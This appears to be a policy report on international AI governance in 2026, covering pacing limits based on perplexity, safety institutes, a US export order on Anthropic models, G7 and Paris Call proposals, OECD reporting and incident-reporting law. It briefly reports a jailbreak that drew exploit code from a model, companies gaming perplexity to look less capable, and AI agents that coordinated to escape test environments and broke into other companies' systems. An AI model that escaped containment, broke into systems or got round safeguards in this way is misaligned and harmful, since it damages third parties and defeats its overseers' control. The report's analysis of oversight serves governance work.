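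Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for instance by finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for such limits on 30 November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

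Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems or writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3.

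Companies could also deliberately raise a model's perplexity to make it look less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

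Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still gained capability at 52 per cent (range 35 to 75 per cent) of the pace of the best open-weight models. If that held for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

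Perplexity scores are also not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.6, so the second wrongly looks much better. Testers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. They would also need a common set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce fairly easily.

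Kaplan would rather track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures give a more complete picture and are probably a better basis for policy. But their scores depend on the prompts, tools and number of attempts used, which makes two institutes' results hard to compare. Perplexity is easier to standardise but leaves out much of what matters, so governments would do well to collect both.

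Supporters of the institutes can use the dispute as evidence. Two companies published curves they had measured themselves, on their own terms, and each has a commercial interest in which measure becomes the common one. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its faults, but they note that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether companies comply. They think auditors might have to read the training methods and data. A government institute could do that, though it would need much deeper access than it needs to test a finished model.

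Kaplan's reply also shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a model without such access. Some lawmakers decide which models need attention by how much computation was used to train them, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to 凤凰网, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

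### Access, secrecy and politics

The most common objection is that institutes depend on the companies' goodwill. A developer can offer a nearly finished model for only a few days, or not at all, and testers who want to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh result. Supporters reply that anyone can test open-weight models without permission, and that companies also benefit from the testing because government experts know things about weapons and hostile states that companies do not. The European Union has given the Commission legal power to request access to models for evaluation. The British and American institutes, however, have relied on agreements for early access, which are a weak basis for an international warning system.

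The clearances that let institute staff see secret results also limit what they can tell other countries. The report on the third joint test identifies the models only as A, B, C and D, even though the test dealt with fairly ordinary risks. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute recommends that testers explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. That works as long as the conclusion itself is safe to publish. If an institute finds that a model can break into a particular kind of hospital system, it may have to keep even that finding secret until someone has repaired the system, and ministers in other countries would have to take its warning on trust.

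Institutes also answer to governments, whose priorities can change. Within two years of the Network's launch, the American institute had a new name and new priorities and had not taken part in two joint tests. American testers still helped shape the common method, because the Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on draft guidance from NIST. Methods seem to survive a change of government better than joint projects do, which is a good reason to write them down early.

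Few countries have institutes that can do this work. The Network has one African member, Kenya, and does not include China, India or Brazil. France's institute has advised testers with small budgets to ask first which decision a test will inform and which result would change that decision, and to start with a light test before paying for a thorough one. Smaller institutes can also add something the others lack. In the joint tests, Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and members supplied native speakers to check the translations. But none of this gave Kenya access to a frontier AI model for testing before the model's release.

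## The view that a small group of allied states should lead

Kenya's testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer, and perhaps the developer's government, lets them. Most developers of frontier AI models are in the United States, so advocates of a small leading group would start with one that includes that country. The American government supports neither the UN Panel nor the scientists' report, but it still takes part in the G7.

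Allies can also share information that they would not give the whole world. The United States, Britain and Canada already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, and every G7 country except Japan belongs to NATO. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about frontier AI risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If the British institute found that the flaw-finding model could break into one kind of hospital system, it could warn its Canadian colleagues that day without telling all 193 governments, which might also alert the attackers.

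A small group should also find it easier to agree. If each government had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a sentence as drafted, whatever the others did, the chance of all seven G7 members accepting it would be about 70 per cent, compared with about one in 20,000 for all 193 UN members. Real governments follow each other's lead, so the true gap is much smaller, but the G7 still has fewer objections to settle.

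G7 members have also kept 74 per cent of the commitments on AI and quantum computing that they made at their 2018 and 2025 summits, according to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. He thinks their interests are converging, because they all want to stop China from winning the AI race and no company wants to follow eight different sets of rules. But many of the 2025 commitments were to get more AI into use, which members wanted to do anyway, and a commitment to share secret test results would be harder to keep.

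### The American order of 12 June

In June 2026 the United States strained trust between G7 members. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations looking for flaws in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. The order was an export control, a legal limit on what a company may supply to foreigners. It applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The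 order covered only these two models from one company, though Kirton describes it as an executive order covering America's best models in general.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that when the company repeated the exercise, many weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

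That account comes from a company defending its product. Still, the dispute shows how a government and a developer can interpret the same result differently when they have no agreed way to judge it. American officials saw a threat to national security, while Anthropic saw routine work for people who defend computer systems.

The order also shut out allies who could have helped settle the question. Britain's institute had worked on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The EU had just been offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

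### Lunch at Evian

Five days after the order, the G7 leaders and several guest countries had a working lunch with more than a dozen AI executives at the Evian summit. Kirton counts it as only the second formal session with business leaders at a G7 summit. The press could not attend, so public accounts rely on participants and on remarks they or their companies released.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He wanted an international forum that would set standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and help countries work together. A single body would then handle most of the steps from evidence to standards.

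Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the United States would lead in close cooperation with other democracies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), he meant that democracies should stay together in the face of authoritarian states.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. He chaired the board from 2011 to 2018. An OpenAI official relayed the comparison to reporters, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), so Carney may have meant it more loosely than it sounds.

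Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the lunch, described a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about security. He said ministers would meet in September to finish the work (Macron 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He said it was a "good thing" that American officials now recognised the dangers of frontier AI models, but called their order "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026).

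These similar proposals differ on who would be in charge. In Macron's version, democracies cooperate without a single leader. Hassabis wanted the United States to lead, and so did Altman in a newspaper article two weeks later. Altman's forum would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Making access to American models a reward for cooperation would give the forum some power, but it would also suit Altman's company, OpenAI, which sells such models.

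DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reports that the leaders left Evian without a joint declaration on AI. None of the nine texts they adopted there was mainly about frontier AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, summed up the lunch for the Associated Press, whose report Newsday carried: "I think the consensus was we need something". Seven governments can agree faster than 193, but these seven apparently needed more time than a lunch allowed, and could not agree while one of them was withholding the technology from the other six.

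### What became of the "trusted partners"

At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, several delegates had raised a more modest idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Under this proposal, the United States would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), which relied on three unnamed diplomats, says these partners could be countries or companies. A fuller version of the report, Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, says G7 countries could then use the models to strengthen their own cyber defences.

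The ban ended before anyone announced such a scheme. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Lutnick said that his government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may also have listened to the allies, but their influence on the outcome is hard to see. In its announcement, Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government research, but it made no similar promises to the other G7 governments. The dispute therefore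 probably widened the gap between what the United States knows and what its allies know.

Access to Mythos 5 remained uncertain. Anthropic had planned to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos, and in July it was still discussing foreign partners with the government. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Later that month, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

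By October the administration had a framework for controlling such models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that this left it unclear whether developers could share models with foreign governments at all. By early December there was apparently still no public scheme for trusted partners. An ally that wanted to test the flaw-finding model would have had to negotiate with both the company and Washington without knowing the rules.

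### Precedents from finance

Finance offers better examples of the G7 turning expert knowledge into rules. The most developed is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded at its Paris summit in 1989 to fight money laundering. The G7 brought in eight other countries and the European Commission. The FATF published forty recommendations in April 1990, nine months after the summit.

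The FATF's method today has four stages:

1. Experts from finance ministries, police forces and regulators study real cases. They might find, for example, that criminals split large sums into deposits too small for a bank to report.
2. Members turn the findings into recommendations, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are and to report suspicious payments. They revise these as crime changes, and added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001.
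3. Officials from other countries review each member. They read its laws, visit for about two weeks and interview officials and bankers. They rate the laws and, separately, how well the laws work in practice. The full membership then debates the report and adopts it.
4. Countries with serious gaps go on a public list. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. For those on the "black list", the FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

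The recommendations are not law, but a country that ignores them can be listed. Banks elsewhere treat payments from a listed country as riskier, so its companies face delays and higher costs. This gives its finance minister a strong reason to change the law, even if nobody at home was asking for it.

The Financial Stability Board shows how a small group can grow. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. They wanted national authorities, international institutions and specialist regulators to compare what they knew about the financial system. The 2008 crisis showed that seven wealthy countries were too few for this, and in 2009 the G20 replaced the forum with the present board, which had more members and a stronger mandate.

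The Financial Stability Board now brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and reaches about 70 more through regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). It cannot make law, so it relies on its members to carry out what they agree. It already deals with part of the problem for which Carney suggested it as a model. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about the effect of frontier AI models on cyber risk and asked authorities to support safe release (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

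A third precedent is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of industrial countries larger than the G7, set it up at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt collapsed and a year before the first G7 summit. After the 2008 crisis, the committee wrote Basel III, a new set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, mistakenly credits G7 leaders with creating the committee after that crisis.

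Brookings uses the Basel Committee as a model for what G7 leaders could do at a summit, but the committee grew out of regular meetings between central bankers who knew each other and supervised the same kind of business. It is a better precedent for the testing institutes of the International Network than for a summit of heads of government.

### What would carry over to AI

An AI body could copy the FATF's first three stages fairly closely. For example, its experts might study ten cases in which criminals used models to find software flaws, and conclude that attacks rose mainly when a developer released its model before software makers could fix them. The body would then recommend that every government require developers to warn software makers before releasing a model. Two years later, Japanese and Canadian officials would visit Germany to check whether it has such a rule and whether any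 developer has followed it.

Rating laws and their effects separately would be especially useful. A government could pass an excellent law on reporting AI incidents and then receive no reports, and reviewers who read only the law would miss this.

The public list is harder to copy. It works because most banks need access to a few currencies and financial centres, which FATF members largely control. Supporters of an AI forum would have to rely on access to American models instead. But a country that lost access could switch to Chinese open-weight models, which many governments already prefer. The punishment might then leave that country's citizens using models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

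The countries that most need checking are also different. Money launderers can exploit weak laws almost anywhere, whereas frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The most important review would therefore be of the United States, the G7's most powerful member, and it is hard to imagine the other six putting it on a grey list. China would be outside the group.

Bank supervisors can also usually demand a bank's records by law, whereas reviewers of AI oversight would often find that the government under review had never seen the evidence either. And the FATF takes years to review all its members. In that time, developers would have replaced every model in the original study several times.

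Starting small and expanding later can also work for AI, as long as the founders plan for the expansion. The G7 accepted that its Financial Stability Forum had too few members only after ten years and a global financial crisis.

### Companies at the table

Brookings wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer of a standards body, but it also wants governments and civil society groups to take part and the results to be enforceable. It argues that if compliance is voluntary, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

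Brookings also proposes widening the scope of the standards. Companies already write technical standards, such as rules for how AI agents communicate with each other. Brookings would add standards for how companies behave, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power and let auditors check their conduct. Without these, it argues, companies would get the single set of rules they want, and governments would only appear to be acting. Google and Meta give money to Brookings, although they probably would not welcome this proposal.

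The worry that companies would write their own rules is realistic. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
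- how easily others could find it

These are sensible questions, and governments had no such scale of their own. But by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. The scale would therefore have supported Anthropic's position in the dispute that led to it. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide where the dangerous scores begin.

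Supporters of a G7 body can reply that companies can take part in a process without controlling it. Banks comment on drafts of the Basel rules, for instance, but supervisors write the final text. Altman himself told the leaders that no single lab should make the decisions.

The Brookings conditions also have a drawback, because every additional seat slows agreement and speed was one of the main reasons for choosing a small group. A sensible compromise would let civil society groups see and criticise drafts without giving them a veto. Enforcement can also come later. The FATF did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000, more than ten years after its founding, and it might never have started if its founders had insisted on penalties from the start.

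### When one member controls access

The June order supports a more serious objection, that allies cannot pool knowledge as equals if one of them can suddenly cut the others off. Chatham House adds that a scheme for selected countries would deepen fears of a lasting gap between countries with access and those without.

One reply is that the United States has this power with or without a forum. Members of a forum could at least agree on how much warning allies should get, what evidence the United States should show them, and whether the allies' testing institutes keep access during a dispute. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, made a similar point to Axios when he asked that strategic partners be included in the process, so that they would apply similar standards and not have controls imposed on them.

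Another argument is that cutting off access would also harm the United States. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry. Gomez wanted democracies to ensure that the G7 also produces the second most capable AI. Kirton argues that the United States cannot protect its own computer systems without information from its allies.

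These replies show that the United States has good reasons to cooperate, but it had the same reasons on 12 June. They would be more convincing if the United States accepted some limit on its discretion, even a promise of a few days' notice. Until then, allies would be wise to keep testing models from other countries and to build expertise that does not depend on an American licence.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

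The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was the closest thing to Macron's platform by December. He launched it on 9 November at a meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, who attended in Paris or by video. Its membership overlaps with the G7's but is quite different.

The Prime Minister of Canada published the first list of signatories, which had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The UK prime minister had joined the meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The longer list includes four of the seven G7 members. The United States, Germany and Italy are not on it, though the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian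 company Domyn signed.

The lists also differ on companies. Canada's names ten, including Japan's Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits without explanation. Canada's list also includes four civil society groups, among them Bengio's LawZero, so the Paris Call partly achieves the broader participation Brookings wanted.

China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions even though his government stayed out, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

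The signatories promised a good deal more than the G7 had:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier AI models, publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and maintain ways to shut down models under their control, even during training.
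- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- All of them will share information about serious incidents and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

A public repository would be valuable to an official in Nairobi or Freetown who has no testing institute. If developers used it properly, it would probably list the forty flaws once the software makers had repaired them, in a form that let officials compare them with other results.

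But the declaration is weaker than the list suggests. Developers will support independent evaluation only as far as this is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now allows little testing could argue that it already complies. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect where authorities have not yet set or recognised any. The declaration contains no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is weak.

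The American companies may also be unable to keep some of their promises. If Anthropic wanted to let French or Japanese experts test its next model, the US government could forbid it, as it did in June.

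## Whether governments can learn what AI companies know in time

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to share what they know about frontier AI models. For now, an official in Rome or Tokyo who wants that knowledge has to rely on existing channels. Companies describe their practices in the G7's Reporting Framework and notify authorities of some incidents, and their staff talk to outside evaluators. The European Commission can demand documents from companies, and government institutes test some models before release. These channels differ a good deal in what information they provide and how quickly, and each of the four views depends on at least one of them.

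### How the Reporting Framework works

At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire in 2024 to monitor how developers apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted the questionnaire that summer and opened it in February 2025.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may take part in the HAIP reporting framework if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot take part.

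The questionnaire has seven sections:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages those risks and protects information
3. what it publishes about its AI systems
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how people can recognise its AI systems and their output
6. what research it does on safety and on risks to society
7. what it does for the wider public, such as training

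The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that answering them would take three to four hours.

The OECD publishes every report in full. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check whether the reporting organisation is eligible, whether it has answered every question and whether the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The organisation itself attests that they are true, and in return the OECD lists it under a Hiroshima brand. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted contrary to its answers, but it would probably have to learn of this from someone else.

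Organisations must also leave out anything confidential. This is sensible for a public website, but it excludes much of what a government would most like to know. For example, a company that had found the forty flaws in the file-transfer program could not responsibly describe them on the site until the program's makers had fixed them.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (OECD, 2026), a questionnaire it had designed partly to make answering easier for small firms. It has 31 numbered questions with follow-ups, and organisations can answer many of them by ticking boxes. Each organisation first states whether it develops models, builds applications or uses them, and then concentrates on the questions for that role. The new version adds questions about AI agents and one about whether a government testing institute took part in evaluating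 the organisation's systems.

Tick-boxes make answers easier to compare, but they can hide large differences. A company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" (letting outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses) whether those outsiders had an afternoon or three months.

### Who has answered

The number of organisations rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 on 2 October 2026, when the first reports under version 2.0 came out, according to 春夏冬. The OECD's list shows four more by late November. The G7 digital ministers had already praised "significantly broader private sector engagement" in May.

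Most of the newcomers do not build frontier AI models. Nine of the 31 organisations are French, whereas none of those that answered in 2025 were, so France probably recruited many of the newcomers during its presidency. The French organisations include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. A preparatory school in South Korea has answered both versions. These organisations may learn something by taking part, but they cannot tell ministers what the next frontier model will be able to do.

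| Developer | First version | Version 2.0, by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025 | Apparently October 2026 |
| Amazon | October 2025 | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Cohere | None | October 2026 |
| Mistral AI | None | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Meta | None | None |
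| xAI | None | None |
| Chinese developers | None | None |

The rules call for a new report at least every 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic went more than 17 months between reports, perhaps because the OECD was revising the questionnaire.

### Two answers to the same question

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* required companies to explain whether and how they share information about AI incidents with others, and whether they make it public.

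OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company shares information. When it considers this appropriate, OpenAI contacts customers, partners or researchers directly, and it publishes posts about incidents with a broader impact. It also makes the disclosures that regulators or the law require, and takes part in voluntary schemes such as sharing red-teaming results. It weighs transparency against security and confidentiality.

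Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same evening, has a much shorter answer. Anthropic refers the reader to a section of its website, as it does for most of the questions. It also says it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to make it easier to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

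These answers show that both companies have ways of sharing information. The detail about the Frontier Model Forum suggests that competitors may hear of a new capability before most governments do. But neither company says how many incidents it had, what it counts as an incident, how quickly it told anyone, or whether it told a government. OpenAI's answer would be true whether it had no incidents that year or fifty. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) recorded "no information found" on Anthropic's framework for reporting serious incidents.

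Another of OpenAI's answers shows why verification matters. In April 2025 the company wrote that it tests models, particularly unreleased ones, in environments that "meet high security standards". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had first escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments. The answer may have been accurate when OpenAI gave it, since the models were much less capable then. But a government that relied on it would have had no warning that the environment could fail.

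Version 2.0 somewhat improves the questions about incidents. Companies now indicate which groups can use their reporting channels, from regulators to the general public, and describe the kind of information they share. Officials can therefore see more easily which companies report to regulators. But companies still don't have to mention any particular incident.

### What studies of the answers found

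In the most thorough study so far, Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, received 110 survey replies, and interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models, so readers often could not compare the reports directly.

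Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and many did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms, despite having more staff to write the answers, and tended to link to their own documents instead. If a company later edits a linked page, the report will no longer show what the company's practice was in 2025.

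The OECD (2025) was more positive in its own study of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*. It said that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but it relied on the companies' descriptions of themselves, which it had not checked.

Bogen and colleagues also found that companies used the questionnaire to clarify who was responsible for what, and that business customers could use the reports to compare suppliers. These benefits are good reasons to keep the framework, even though governments were never likely to get a warning about a particular model from it.

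Outsiders could make the reports more useful by scoring them, as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models does with other company documents. The center gave Anthropic a point for explaining how it acquires training data (Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*) but gave OpenAI none (Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*). Both companies had published a paragraph on the subject, but Anthropic's was more specific and described how its web crawler treats websites' instructions. Companies may resist being scored. When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 organisations that had answered the G7 questionnaire, they heard objections to their idea of ranking or scoring the reports, according to Bogen and colleagues.

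### Incident reports

Incident reports can reach governments within days because an event triggers them, rather than an annual deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points to long experience with incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare.

The OECD has worked on common terms for such reports. It separates harm that has happened, which it grades as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, from harm that might still happen, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. In early 2025 it added a common reporting format, which countries can use for both voluntary and mandatory reports, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes. If Germany and Japan both used it after attacks on their hospitals, their officials could quickly see whether the same kind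 of model was involved, but the format does not require anyone to report.

European and Californian law both require some AI developers to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. For companies that follow the EU code of practice, this means a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

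These deadlines would help if criminals used the flaw-finding model to shut down a hospital, but not in the week when the company's engineers first noticed the forty flaws, because nothing had yet gone wrong. Under the OECD's definitions this would count as potential harm, but the European duty applies mainly to harm that has occurred. California's law is slightly broader. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

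OpenAI wants California to extend the law to earlier stages of development. *Pacing our model development* describes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The break-in at Hugging Face happened at that stage, so the proposal addresses a real gap.

Each report also goes to only one authority. California's law allows the state to pass reports to the federal government but does not provide for sending them to Canada or Japan. Chinese rules require generative AI providers to report illegal content and misuse to Chinese authorities, as the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025. Officials in Sacramento, Brussels or Beijing could therefore know about a serious incident for weeks before any other government heard of it.

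### The Commission's power to demand information

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission can also demand documents and fine a company that sends misleading ones, whereas the OECD can at most remove the name of a company that misleads it from a web page.

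The Commission may soon use these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report from 4 December cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

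Investigators could ask for details that outsiders do not have. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists some of the decisions OpenAI's employees had to make during its incident: whether and how to supervise an unreleased model, what to do on discovering that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume training after a partial repair. A government that wants to prevent another escape would learn more from why employees made these choices than from a general description of the company's safety policy.

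The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission can demand information about a model only once it is on the market, even though a warning would be most useful while the model is still in the laboratory. Supporters of the investigations could reply that the exemption was meant to protect research, and that an agent that breaks into another company's computers is no longer just research. This seems reasonable as policy, but a court might read the law differently.

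The incidents happened in the summer and became known because the companies disclosed them. The Commission asked its questions in the autumn, and any formal investigation would start in the winter. Legal powers are therefore better suited to finding out why something went wrong than to discovering it early.

### Staff, outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

Much of what a company knows about a new model is not yet written down. An engineer may notice that the model behaves oddly when it has browser access and mention this to an outside evaluator long before anyone writes a report. Evaluators also need company staff to tell them which results are reliable and which came from a faulty test.

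On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

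The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's way of communicating about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control such information. Details of an unreleased model can help attackers or competitors, and a company that cannot trust its staff to follow the rules may give evaluators less access. But the company also decides what counts as sensitive, so it can use the same rules to withhold embarrassing findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting sensitive details or withholding embarrassing findings without knowing what the three shared and what its agreement with METR allowed.

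Either way, the dismissals may have changed how other employees behave. Someone who used to answer an evaluator's question in five minutes might now ask a lawyer first, and reply a week later or not at all. In its 2025 report to the OECD, OpenAI named METR as one of the outside organisations that add a layer of validation for key risks. The OECD had not asked what OpenAI's staff may tell METR, and the report did not explain it.

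California's law would not necessarily protect an employee in this position. It covers certain staff who report serious concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. A written agreement on what staff may discuss with evaluators, with a copy for a government institute, would reduce the risk for both sides.

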